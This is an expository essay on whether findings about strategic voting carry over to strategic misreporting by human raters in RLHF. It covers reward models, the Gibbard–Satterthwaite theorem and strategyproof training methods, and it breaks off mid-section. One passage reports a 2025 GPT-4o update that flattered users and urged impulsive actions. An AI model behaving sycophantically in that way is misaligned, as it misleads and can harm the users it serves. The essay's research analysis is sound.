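# Why findings on strategic voting may not transfer to strategic feedback in AI training

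## How people's preferences train a model, and what it means to misreport them

Strategic voting means casting a ballot that differs from one's real preference in order to get a better result. For example, a voter whose favourite candidate has no chance may vote for the more tolerable of the two front-runners. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have studied the practice for half a century. Something similar can now happen in AI training. Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgments of their answers, and anyone who gives such a judgment can misreport their preference to push the system the way they want. A rater here is anyone whose feedback trains a model, whether a company pays them to compare answers or they use a chatbot at home and occasionally click a thumbs-up button. Whether insincere raters behave like insincere voters and do the same sort of damage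 depends on what happens to a rating after the rater gives it.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Some of these continuations may be repetitive or offensive. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and behave acceptably, and one widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, break it into steps: people judge answers, developers fit a second model to those judgments, and then they train the language model against that second model.

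To collect the judgments, developers give the language model a prompt, have it write two answers, and ask a rater which is better. Some developers ask instead for a ranking of several answers or a numerical score. The rater may be told what to look for, such as helpfulness. The resulting records are called preference data.

No one can rate every answer a model might give, so developers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula much older than chatbots, links these numbers to the raters' choices. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

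$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers A to B, which depends only on A's score minus B's. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, and 88% when A leads by 2. As the lead grows, it approaches but never reaches 100%.

Fitting runs the formula in reverse. Developers already have the choices, and they look for the scores that make those choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimize a penalty, which for each recorded comparison is

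$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}))}\right)$$

If A leads B by 2, the formula gives an 88% probability that a rater picks A. One more rater who picks A therefore pushes the lead up with a force of 0.12, while one who picks B pushes it down with a force of 0.88, about seven times as hard. The scores stop moving when the total upward and downward forces balance, which for a lead of 2 happens when 88 raters in 100 pick A.

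A's lead comes out at 2 whether the other 12 picked B because they misread the answers, hold different values from the rest, or lied. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, points out that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of one shared truth. Where people genuinely disagree, the survey argues, fitting a reward model becomes a way of combining preferences, closely related to an old voting rule that ranks options by their Borda score (an option's average success in pairwise comparisons against the others). Few raters would recognize this as a vote, because in the basic pipeline a single rater judges each set of answers and nobody tallies the judgments. According to the survey, though, developers in many deployments reduce the judgments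 to the majority's choice before they fit the reward model.

The last step changes the language model itself. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also penalize drift away from the starting model, and a setting written β controls how far the scores can override that penalty. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer y a probability proportional to

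$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

which is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Take two answers that the starting model gives equally often and whose scores differ by half a point. At β = 1 the higher-scoring answer ends up with 62% of the probability that the two share, and at β = 10 it ends up with more than 99%. This is why Halpern and colleagues warn that errors which look minor in the reward model can become large in the behaviour of the finished system.

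Some developers skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. Either way, raters judge only a tiny sample, so training has to generalize: it must extend their judgments to answers nobody rated and prompts nobody tried, and from the few people who gave feedback to everyone who uses the model.

### What developers say they collect

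Developers' documents from 2025 and 2026 vary in how clearly they describe which judgments the developers use, and they are clearest about paid raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports that the company engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure that the EU's AI Act requires, lists preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists human-preference data, along with instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data, and Google gives the same list for its Gemma 4 models.

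On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes taken together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. OpenAI did not blame insincere clicks, but said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The feedback may therefore have been entirely honest and still have pushed the model toward behaviour the company did not want.

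Of these sources, only OpenAI's 2025 account clearly describes using the thumb itself as a score. The others describe training on data that users share through feedback, which is a different use. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that a click lets the company train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic has a similar rule for chats and coding sessions where a user reports feedback, and Anthropic (2026) lists user data from feedback or bug reports among the training data for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026.

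It is even less clear how ordinary users' side-by-side choices are used. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows a user two answers to the same query and asks for the better one, and proposes a way to turn these choices into training data. In 2025, OpenAI said it measures these choices when it tests a candidate model on a small number of users before launch. Used this way, the choices are much more like votes, because they help the company decide whether to release a particular candidate. OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some expert testers' doubts because the users who tried it had responded well. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on interactions with ChatGPT and with its coding product, Codex, but doesn't mention thumbs-up or thumbs-down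 ratings or side-by-side choices. Users can't tell from these documents whether choosing between two answers will train a model, help select one, or do neither.

Human preference data is only one of several training signals. OpenAI says it first tunes a model on ideal responses written by people or other models, then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources. These signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. Anthropic aims its post-training at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. In constitutional AI, a separate model uses written principles like these to compare answers, which produces preference data without human raters. Both companies also train on synthetic text from other models, and OpenAI has experienced professionals create examples of real-world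 knowledge work.

Neither company's EU summary states how much weight human preferences carry relative to everything else. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* criticizes such summaries for vague and incomplete information. It gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's a C and a D+. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much one rater's report, true or false, changes a current model.

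### Sincere, mistaken and strategic reports

A person misreports strategically when they report a preference they do not hold in order to get the model to behave later in a way they prefer. A sincere report matches what the person prefers.

How a rater can misreport depends on the form of the feedback. On a numerical scale, a rater can exaggerate. A comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer, but the rater can still misreport by picking the one they like less. Suppose a rater likes answer A best, B next and C least, and expects B to be A's main rival. When the developer asks about A and B, the rater picks A. When the developer asks about B and C, the rater picks C despite preferring B, because a loss to C lowers B's score. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a user who finds an answer acceptable but wishes the model took a harder line might click thumbs-down to push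 it further. Users can also write their own prompts and choose whether to rate an answer at all, which paid raters usually cannot do.

Plenty of reports are unreliable without being strategic. A rater who wavers between two close answers, and who might choose differently tomorrow, adds noise, which is what the Bradley–Terry formula assumes lies behind disagreement. A careless rater clicks without reading. Cai and Li give carelessness an exact form. If a share p of all people would prefer the answer from model A to the answer from model B, then a given user picks A's answer with probability

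$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where η, the user's attentiveness, lies between 0 and 1. With p at 80%, a fully attentive user picks A's answer 80% of the time, a half-attentive one 65%, and a user with η = 0 is tossing a coin. Companies can monitor the raters they pay, for instance by slipping in questions whose right answer they know, but they cannot do this with users, who ask whatever they like. Cai and Li's remedy is to draw the two answers from models of different strength, estimate each user's attentiveness from how often the user favours the stronger model, and discard the labels of the inattentive.

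That filter would do little against a strategic rater. Someone who answers honestly about cooking and code, and falsely only about immigration, would favour the stronger model nearly as often as any attentive user and would pass. Random clicks also tend to cancel out over many raters, or at worst shrink the gaps between scores, whereas strategic reports are biased in a chosen direction.

Saboteurs also misreport their preferences, but their aim differs from that of strategic raters. Someone who rates insecure code above safe code, hoping that the model will write insecure code for other people, wants the model to fail at its job. A strategic rater wants the model to behave as they think best, and lies because honesty seems less likely to achieve that. The distinction is sometimes unclear, since people can disagree about whether a change improves or damages the model. A paid rater who follows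 the company's guidelines and picks an answer they personally dislike is neither a saboteur nor a strategic rater, because they are doing what the developer asked and not trying to influence the result.

### One misreporter among three

Conitzer and colleagues give a numerical example. Three raters score one answer from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two think it deserves a 6. If all three report sincerely and the developer averages the scores, the answer gets (3 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 5. If the first rater suspects that the others will score the answer higher and reports 0 to compensate, the average drops to (0 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 4. Misreporting brings the average one point closer to the 3 this rater believes in, but leaves it two points below the 6 the others wanted instead of one.

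If the developer instead takes the median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, the lie has no effect. The median of 0, 6, 6 is 6, and so is the median of 3, 6, 6. Lying doesn't help when all the ratings differ, either. Suppose the true ratings are 3, 5 and 8, so the median is 5. The rater at 3 wants a lower result, but any report from 0 to 5 leaves the median at 5, and any higher report raises it. The rater at 8 wants a higher result but can only leave the median at 5 or lower it. The rater at 5 already has the result they want.

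The median is therefore strategyproof in this setting, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. No reasonable rule for ordinary elections has this property, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The median has it here because each rater, as Conitzer and colleagues assume, wants only a result as close as possible to their own true rating.

The unimpressed rater is much like a voter in a small election. They want to influence one number for one answer, they can guess fairly well what the other two raters will report, and the lie works because the developer averages the ratings. Feedback for AI training differs from an election in four ways. A ballot settles one contest among the listed candidates, while a rating becomes training data from which a model generalizes to questions no rater saw. Most elections that scholars have studied take place once, whereas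 raters give feedback continuously and on successive versions of a model. Voters know how officials will count their ballots, but raters do not know the aggregation rule, which turns many people's reports into one outcome. Voters can also consult polls before they vote, while a rater cannot see what the other raters reported.

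## What studies of strategic voting found and what they assumed

### A chance to gain always exists

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers elections where voters rank the options and a fixed rule picks a winner from the rankings. *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2019) lists its conditions. There are at least three options, and the rule always picks exactly one winner. The rule never picks an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative, and no voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins. Under any such rule, there is at least one set of preferences for which some voter gets a result they like better by submitting a false ranking while everyone else's ballot stays the same.

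The Borda count, with some fixed way of breaking ties, is a rule of this kind. Suppose three people choose among A, B, C and D, and each ballot gives 3 points to the option in first place, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last. Two people rank the options A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. If everyone votes sincerely, A beats B by 8 points to 7. If the third person moves A to the bottom of their ballot, A falls to 6 points and B wins with 7.

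The theorem's conclusion can fail when one of its conditions isn't met. In a majority vote between two options, for example, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. The theorem also doesn't apply to the median rating discussed earlier, because it covers only rules that must handle any ranking a voter might hold. Gibbard noted that if officials draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, no voter has a reason to misreport their favourite.

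The theorem shows only that some voter could gain by lying in at least one possible election. A rule counts as manipulable whether such elections are one in a trillion or almost all of them. The theorem also doesn't measure whether lying does harm. The lie above denied two people out of three their favourite, but another lie might elect an option that most people prefer. And a voter may not be able to find the profitable lie. Holliday and Pacuit point out that theorists usually assume the would-be manipulator knows both how everyone else will vote and how the rule works, and Conitzer and colleagues note that voters who lack either kind of knowledge may have less incentive to lie. Political scientists try to estimate separately, from surveys and election results, how many voters actually cast tactical ballots.

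Mathematicians have since tried to work out how common these chances are. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) contains a proof that, with three options, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is very close to a dictatorship or to electing only two of the options. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, dealt with four or more options. They supposed that every combination of rankings is equally likely and that the rule treats all options alike. The share of combinations in which some voter can gain by lying is then at least

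$$10^{-4}\,\varepsilon^2\, n^{-3}\, q^{-30}$$

where n is the number of voters, q is the number of options, and ε, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far the rule is from the nearest dictatorship. For ten voters and four options, this guarantees at most about one case in ten trillion trillion. But the formula gives a floor, and the true share may be far higher. The comparable bounds in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) are, by that paper's own account, not tight. The floor also sinks fairly slowly as the electorate grows, to an eighth when the number of voters doubles. Computer scientists had hoped to protect elections with rules under which a profitable lie is hard to compute, and Isaksson and colleagues concluded that this cannot hide such lies completely.

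### One liar among sincere voters

To find out whether lying does harm, researchers compare welfare with and without it. Welfare is the total or average benefit people get, judged by their true preferences. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022) simulates elections in which everyone is sincere and elections in which one voter casts the ballot that benefits them most. This voter knows the voting rule and every other ballot, and the other voters don't react.

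The 15 rules tested are all scoring rules, which award points by position on the ballot, as the Borda count does. Plurality, where each voter names one option, gives one point to first place and none to the rest. Other rules give one point to everything in the top half of the ballot. Some rules are top-heavy, with the largest gaps in points between the highest places, and some are bottom-heavy, with the largest gaps between the lowest.

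Most of the simulated elections had 10 voters and between 3 and 100 options, and the researchers averaged results over 10,000 sets of preferences for each combination of settings. They drew the preferences from nine models. In the simplest, a voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. In some, voters and options are points in a space, and each voter prefers the nearer options. In others, voters hold noisy versions of one or two shared rankings. Two models used real data, one from 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and one from judges' rankings at a skating event. For these two, the number of voters ran from 3 to 100.

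They measured welfare in three ways: by the winner's average position in the voters' true rankings, by its position in the ranking of the voter who liked it least, and by a product of positions that balances the two. Each measure runs from 0 to 100. In the four-option example above, the lie lowers the average measure from 89 to 78.

The manipulator almost always lowered welfare. Under the Borda count, a lie cannot raise welfare on the average measure, because the sincere Borda winner is by definition the option with the best average position. Welfare fell most under bottom-heavy rules, since one voter can make a popular option lose by ranking it last. In the skating data, where one skater was clearly the best, a single liar among 100 voters could still force a worse result under these rules. Under the Borda count, a liar could no longer do so once there were 50 voters, and under the top-heavy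 rules sincere ballots began to outweigh the lie at about 10.

Plurality was one of the few rules under which welfare rose consistently when someone lied. It counts only first choices, so the option that wins when everyone votes honestly may be one that most voters dislike, and a lie can then produce a better outcome. Even with this gain, plurality usually had the lowest welfare of all the rules.

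Ianovski and colleagues chose small electorates deliberately. They concede that in a national election one voter almost never changes the result and can't know how everyone else will vote, but a member of a hiring committee can ask the others. They also cite simulations in which manipulators did less damage. Lu and colleagues used data from an Irish constituency and the Borda count to model a group of strategic voters with only probabilistic knowledge of the other votes. The group could often change the result but never cut welfare by more than 5%, because it was more likely to succeed with a candidate whom many sincere voters already liked.

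### Voters who respond to one another

Other voters may notice a manipulation and respond to it. Ianovski and colleagues describe Chen and Yang's model of open primaries, in which supporters of party B may help choose party A's candidate. Welfare was lowest when only B's supporters were strategic and backed A's most extreme candidate. It was highest when everyone was strategic, because A's supporters then shifted toward a moderate.

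In *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, Kavner and Xia (2021) analysed plurality elections in which any voter may change their vote in response to the others. Voters begin with sincere ballots. Then, one at a time, voters who can get a better result by switching do so. They see all the current votes but do not think ahead. This process always ends, and the option leading when nobody can gain by switching wins.

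In one of their examples, nine people choose among three options, and the option that comes first in the alphabet wins any tie:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, C, B |
| 3 | C, B, A |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 1 | B, A, C |

Each option gets three sincere votes, so A wins the tie, although five of the nine voters rank it last. One of C's supporters then switches to B, their second choice. B wins with four votes, and no voter can then get a result they prefer by switching. If a voter gets a benefit of 2 when their first choice wins, 1 for their second and 0 for their last, the total benefit rises from 7 to 9. If one of the two voters who rank the options B, C, A had switched to C first, C could have won, with a total benefit of 11.

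Kavner and Xia proved that revising ballots raises total benefit on average if every ranking is equally likely. The gain comes from near-ties, because no single voter can change the result otherwise. When two options are tied for the lead, supporters of the trailing options switch to whichever of the two they prefer, and the one that a majority prefers head to head wins. The probability of a two-way tie among n voters is proportional to 1/√n, and when switching changes the winner, the voters who prefer the new winner outnumber the others by an amount proportional to √n. The product is constant, so the average gain in total benefit stays roughly constant as the electorate grows, and the gain per person shrinks toward zero. Kavner and Xia also simulated elections with four options and 100 to 1,000 voters, using 10 million random sets of preferences for each size. Average welfare rose only slightly,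 since in most elections nobody had a reason to switch.

The possible losses are much larger. Take 14 voters, arranged in the way that Kavner and Xia use in their proof:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, C, B |
| 5 | B, A, C |
| 3 | C, B, A |
| 1 | C, A, B |

With sincere ballots, A and B tie on five votes and A wins. C's supporters then start to switch, and more of them prefer B to A, so B wins. The total benefit drops from 16 to 13 because A's supporters rank B last, while B's supporters would have been fairly content with A. With 140 voters in the same pattern, the loss is 45. Kavner and Xia proved that the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of voters.

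The average gain also depends on the preference model. Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, acknowledge that researchers widely regard equally likely rankings as implausible, and they try a different model with three options. Each voter has the ranking A, B, C with probability p and the ranking B, C, A with probability p. Otherwise, the voter puts C first and is equally likely to rank A or B second. For large electorates with an even number of voters, revising votes lowers average welfare if p is above 0.4 and raises it if p is below 0.4. If the number of voters is odd, revising raises average welfare in either case. A result that depends on whether the number of voters is odd or even offers little practical reassurance, and Kavner and Xia report that experiments with human subjects have been inconclusive.

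Lehtinen's simulations, which Ianovski and colleagues also summarize, found much larger gains from strategic voting. His voters choose among three candidates, differ in how strong their preferences are, and receive an imprecise signal of each candidate's support. Under plurality, the candidate with the highest total benefit to voters won about 35% of the time when voters were sincere and up to 95% when they were strategic. Voters with a strong preference between two candidates are more likely to vote tactically than those who hardly care, so tactical ballots reflect some of the strength of preference that sincere plurality ballots omit. But strategic voting lowered the chance of electing a candidate who would beat each of the others head to head.

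### Voters who hold private information

In all these studies, voters know which option they prefer. In *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2023) instead studied voters whose preference depends on a fact they cannot observe. Their running example is a vote on stricter COVID rules. Some people always want the rules, some never do, and the rest want them only if the virus is dangerous. Each voter has a private, unreliable signal of the danger. Han and colleagues count the vote as a success when it produces the result that would win if everyone knew the true danger.

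Voters can make a mistake here by following their own signals. Suppose each voter receives a "high risk" signal with 90% probability if the risk is high and 40% if it is low. Ten voters follow their signals, and an eleventh must decide how to vote. The eleventh vote matters only if the others split five to five. If the risk were high, about nine of the ten would typically vote for the rules, so an even split is strong evidence that the risk is low. If high and low risk were equally likely to begin with, low risk is about 60 times as likely as high after a tie, even if the eleventh voter's own signal was "high risk". That voter should therefore vote against the rules. This vote hides the voter's own evidence, but the voter casts it to reach the decision they would want if they knew the truth.

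Han and colleagues let groups of voters coordinate their votes before receiving their signals, and looked for sets of strategies that no group could gain more than a negligible amount by abandoning. As the number of voters grows, the probability that such strategies produce the informed majority's choice approaches 100%. Sincere voting, in which each person votes as if deciding alone, does equally well only when it also meets this condition.

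They illustrate this with electorates of 20 to 500 people. The rules need 60% of the vote to pass, and 20% of voters always want them, 30% never do, and the undecided 50% want them only if the risk is high. If the risk is high, 75% of signals are "high risk". When undecided voters follow their signals, the expected share for the rules is then 20% + (50% × 75%) = 57.5%, which is below 60%, and failure becomes more likely as the electorate grows. The undecided voters do better if they vote for the rules 96% of the time after a "high risk" signal and 48% of the time after a "low risk" one. The expected share is then 62% if the risk is high and about 49% if it is low, so a large electorate almost always decides correctly.

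For this to work, every voter must know the prior probability of high risk, how reliable the signals are, and what fraction of the electorate belongs to each group. The model has only two options, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply. Han and colleagues expect more complicated results with three or more options.

### The assumptions side by side

None of these studies lets a vote on one question affect the answer to another. Feedback for AI training differs from an election in three other ways, and the studies vary more on those.

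| Result | Single ballot | Known rule | Knowledge of others' votes | Outcome confined to the question voted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: a profitable lie exists | Yes | Needed to find the lie, not for it to exist | Needed to find the lie, not for it to exist | Yes |
| Ianovski and colleagues: one liar usually lowers welfare | Yes | Yes | Complete, but only for the liar | Yes |
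| Kavner and Xia (2021): revising ballots raises average welfare slightly | No, voters revise until nobody gains | Yes | Complete and up to date, for everyone who revises | Yes |
| Han and colleagues: strategic voters reach the informed majority's choice | Yes | Yes | Everyone knows the make-up of the electorate and the reliability of signals, but not the actual ballots | Yes |

The favourable results depend most on knowledge of others' votes. The liar in Ianovski and colleagues' simulations knows every ballot, but nobody else needs to know anything. In Kavner and Xia's elections, the gain arises because supporters of trailing options can see a near-tie and respond to each other's switches, so everyone who revises must see the current votes. Han and colleagues' voters never see a ballot, but they must know enough about the electorate to work out how far to depart from their own signals. The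 figures of 96% and 48% depend on how many people will vote for or against the rules regardless. Lehtinen's voters need less information, but they still receive a signal of how much support each candidate has.

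## The view that the findings carry over

The argument for carrying the voting findings over is that a developer who trains a model on many people's preferences is running an election. Fitting a reward model turns conflicting judgments into one ranking of answers, just as counting ranked ballots turns conflicting votes into one ranking of candidates. If the comparison holds, results about insincere voters also apply to insincere raters. Theorists have made the comparison exact in some special cases.

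### A reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with observing that standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, which can give raters a reason to misreport. The equivalence is exact under ideal conditions, where there is one prompt with a fixed set of answers, raters compare every pair equally often and in large numbers, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

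The proof is short. Once the upward and downward pushes on an answer's score balance, the average success that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for the answer equals the average success that raters gave it:

$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}} = \text{Borda score of } A$$

where m is the number of answers. Now suppose A has a higher score than C. Against any third answer, the formula predicts more success for A than for C, because A's lead over that answer is larger. When A and C meet, the formula gives A more than 50% and C less. A's predicted average is therefore higher than C's, and so is its Borda score, since the two are equal. The order of the scores is the order of the Borda scores.

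The lie that changed the Borda winner in the earlier four-option example therefore works here too. With honest comparisons from the same three people, A's average success is 8/9 and B's is 7/9. If the third rater, whose favourite is B, instead picks C over A and D over A and answers the other four comparisons honestly, A's average success falls to 6/9 and B gets the top score.

A reward model must also produce a ranking when majorities contradict each other. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) points out that the Bradley–Terry model makes a strong assumption about the structure of people's preferences. The model gives each answer a single number, so it cannot represent majority preferences that form a cycle. Among the 14 voters in the earlier example from Kavner and Xia, 8 prefer B to A, 9 prefer C to B, and 10 prefer A to C. A reward model fitted to all their comparisons would rank A first,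 because A wins 16 of its 28 comparisons and B and C win 13 each.

### Every election fits inside a training problem

Kleine Buening and colleagues start from a model of raters. Each answer has a list of features, which are numbers that might describe its length or its caution, and the developer knows them. Each rater i has a weight for every feature, and the benefit they get from an answer a is

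$$r_i(a) = \theta_{i,1}\,\phi_1(a) + \theta_{i,2}\,\phi_2(a) + \dots + \theta_{i,d}\,\phi_d(a)$$

where the φ's are the answer's features, the θ's are the rater's weights, and d is the number of features. Each rater judges a set of comparisons that the developer has chosen, and picks answers with the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula. An honest rater uses their true weights, and a strategic rater answers as if they had different ones. Raters care about how the finished model behaves, and welfare is their average benefit. Strategyproof here means that no rater can expect to gain by adopting false weights.

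Any election with ranked ballots can be written as a training problem of this kind. Each candidate becomes a possible answer to a single prompt, with a feature that no other answer has. Each voter becomes a rater who puts a weight of 1 on their favourite, slightly less than 1 on their second choice, and almost 0 on everything else. A strategyproof training method would therefore also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule either always follows one voter or can only elect one of two fixed options.

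Both kinds of rule can do very badly. Suppose a method always follows the first of ten raters. That rater's favourite answer is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the other nine, whose favourite is the first rater's second choice. The total benefit is about 1, when it could have been almost 10. A method limited to two answers does even worse if nobody likes either of them.

Choosing at random doesn't help much. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of rules of these two kinds. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favourite, and all ten have the same second choice, which they like almost as much. Drawing a rater at random and using their favourite gives a total welfare of about 1, while the shared second choice gives almost 10. A lottery over pairs of answers could pick the right compromise by luck, so the proof includes many possible compromises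 to make this unlikely. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves in its worst case at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, or 1% for 100 raters.

This is the most direct transfer from voting theory to AI training, and it is sound as a statement about what no method can guarantee, because a method that has to handle every training problem must handle those that are really elections. But the construction produces an election by removing generalization. There is only one prompt, and since the answers have no features in common, the developer learns nothing about the others from a judgment about one. The result also shows only how much a developer loses by ruling out lies completely. A developer who tolerates some lying may lose much less, or more, and finding out which requires studying what liars can do to particular methods.

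### What one strategic rater can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues examine two existing methods that estimate each rater's weights separately and then combine them, and neither is strategyproof. MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the model's benefit to the rater who benefits least. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximizes the average benefit, using cautious estimates.

Their example for MaxMin-RLHF has two raters, two features and two possible answers. Rater 1 has weights (1, 0) and so cares only about the first feature. Rater 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2). Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has features (3/4, 0).

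| True benefit | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a, chosen if both are honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer b, chosen if rater 1 lies | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5625 |

If both raters are honest, the method picks a, because the worst-off rater gets 0.5 from a and only 0.375 from b. Suppose rater 1 instead reports weights of (1, −1), falsely claiming to dislike the second feature. By these weights, a is worth 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 to rater 1, and b is still worth 0.75. The worst-off rater now appears to get 0 from a and 0.375 from b, so the method picks b. The lie works because the method favors the worst-off rater, and rater 1 has pretended to be that rater.

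Kleine Buening and colleagues calculate only rater 1's gain, but the other figures in the table follow from their numbers. The worst-off rater drops from 0.5 to 0.375, so the method fails by the standard it was built to meet, though the average rises from 0.5 to 0.5625. If the method could mix the two answers, it would respond to the lie by giving b with probability 4/7. Rater 1 would still gain, ending up with about 0.64, and the average would be about 0.54.

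A small change to the example reverses the lie's effect on average benefit. Suppose rater 2 has weights of (0, 1), and so cares only about the second feature, and the developer maximizes average benefit, as Pessimistic Social Welfare does. Honest reports again select a, and the same lie again selects b. Rater 1 gains as before, but rater 2 falls from 0.5 to 0 and the average falls from 0.5 to 0.375. As in the simulations by Ianovski and colleagues, the harm depends on the rule and on how far the liar's interests differ from everyone else's.

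One strategic rater can eliminate almost all of the group's benefit. Suppose ten raters judge answers on three features. Nine care only about the first feature, each with a weight of 1/9. The tenth cares only about the second, with a weight of 1. Answer a scores almost exactly 1 on the first feature and 0 on the others. Answer b scores 0.01 on the second feature and almost exactly 1 on the third, which nobody cares about. Honest reports select a, which gives the nine a total benefit of almost 1. If the tenth rater instead claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, b wins very narrowly. The total benefit drops to 0.01, all of which goes to the tenth rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the possible misalignment from one strategic rater as arbitrarily large, because the 0.01 can be made as small as one likes.

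The example depends on the liar claiming a preference nine times as strong as anyone else's. In the Bradley–Terry formula, raters with stronger preferences choose more consistently. The nine honest raters pick a over b only 53% of the time, while the liar picks b 73% of the time. If the developer scaled every rater's weights to the same overall strength, the nine would outweigh the one and this lie would fail, but the developer would lose real information about who cares most. The example also needs answers that differ greatly in a feature no rater cares about. It proves that such cases exist, but unlike the simulations of Ianovski and colleagues, it doesn't indicate how common they are.

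### A median for models

In voting theory, the median is a remedy for exaggeration, and Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt it to training. They call their method Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable.

The developer estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error for each estimate, and then takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, there is a range of possible medians. The developer scores each candidate model using the medians in that range that are least favourable to it, and selects the model with the highest score.

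To see why raters gain nothing by lying, suppose first that the developer knows every reported weight exactly and that a model can have any combination of feature values between −1 and 1. The best model then sets each feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative. A rater who likes a feature already has what they want if the median is positive. If it is negative, exaggerating doesn't move the median, just as with ratings, and reporting a negative weight wouldn't help either.

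With estimated weights, mistakes can push a median across zero, which leaves some room for manipulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from lying is at most a constant multiple of

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κᵢ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the range of possible behaviour poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The method's shortfall in welfare also has a bound, and this shrinks as the number of raters grows, provided that the number of comparisons per rater grows fast enough with it.

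This doesn't contradict the 1/k result, because the method works only for a restricted class of problems. The most demanding restriction is that the features can vary independently. A real model can't make the same answer as brief as possible and as thorough as possible, and the condition also fails in the worst-case examples above, where a and b are the only answers. The developer must also know the right features and have enough comparisons from each rater to estimate their weights. A company might get enough comparisons from paid workers, but is unlikely to get them from a user who rates answers twice a year.

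The welfare guarantee also relies on the median weight being close to the average weight. Suppose 60% of raters mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −1, and 40% strongly like it, with a weight of 5. The average weight is 1.4, so welfare is highest when the model has the feature. But the median is −1, so the method removes it, and recruiting more raters from the same population would not change this. The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people feel, even though the strength of their feelings sometimes matters.

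In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a model provider design payment rules alongside the training rules to encourage truthful reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, so their method doesn't use them.

### When training is a strategyproof vote on each question

The argument so far has treated training as an election that is vulnerable to strategic voting. But *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez et al., 2026) finds that in a limiting case, ordinary RLHF belongs to a family of rules under which honest feedback is always the best strategy.

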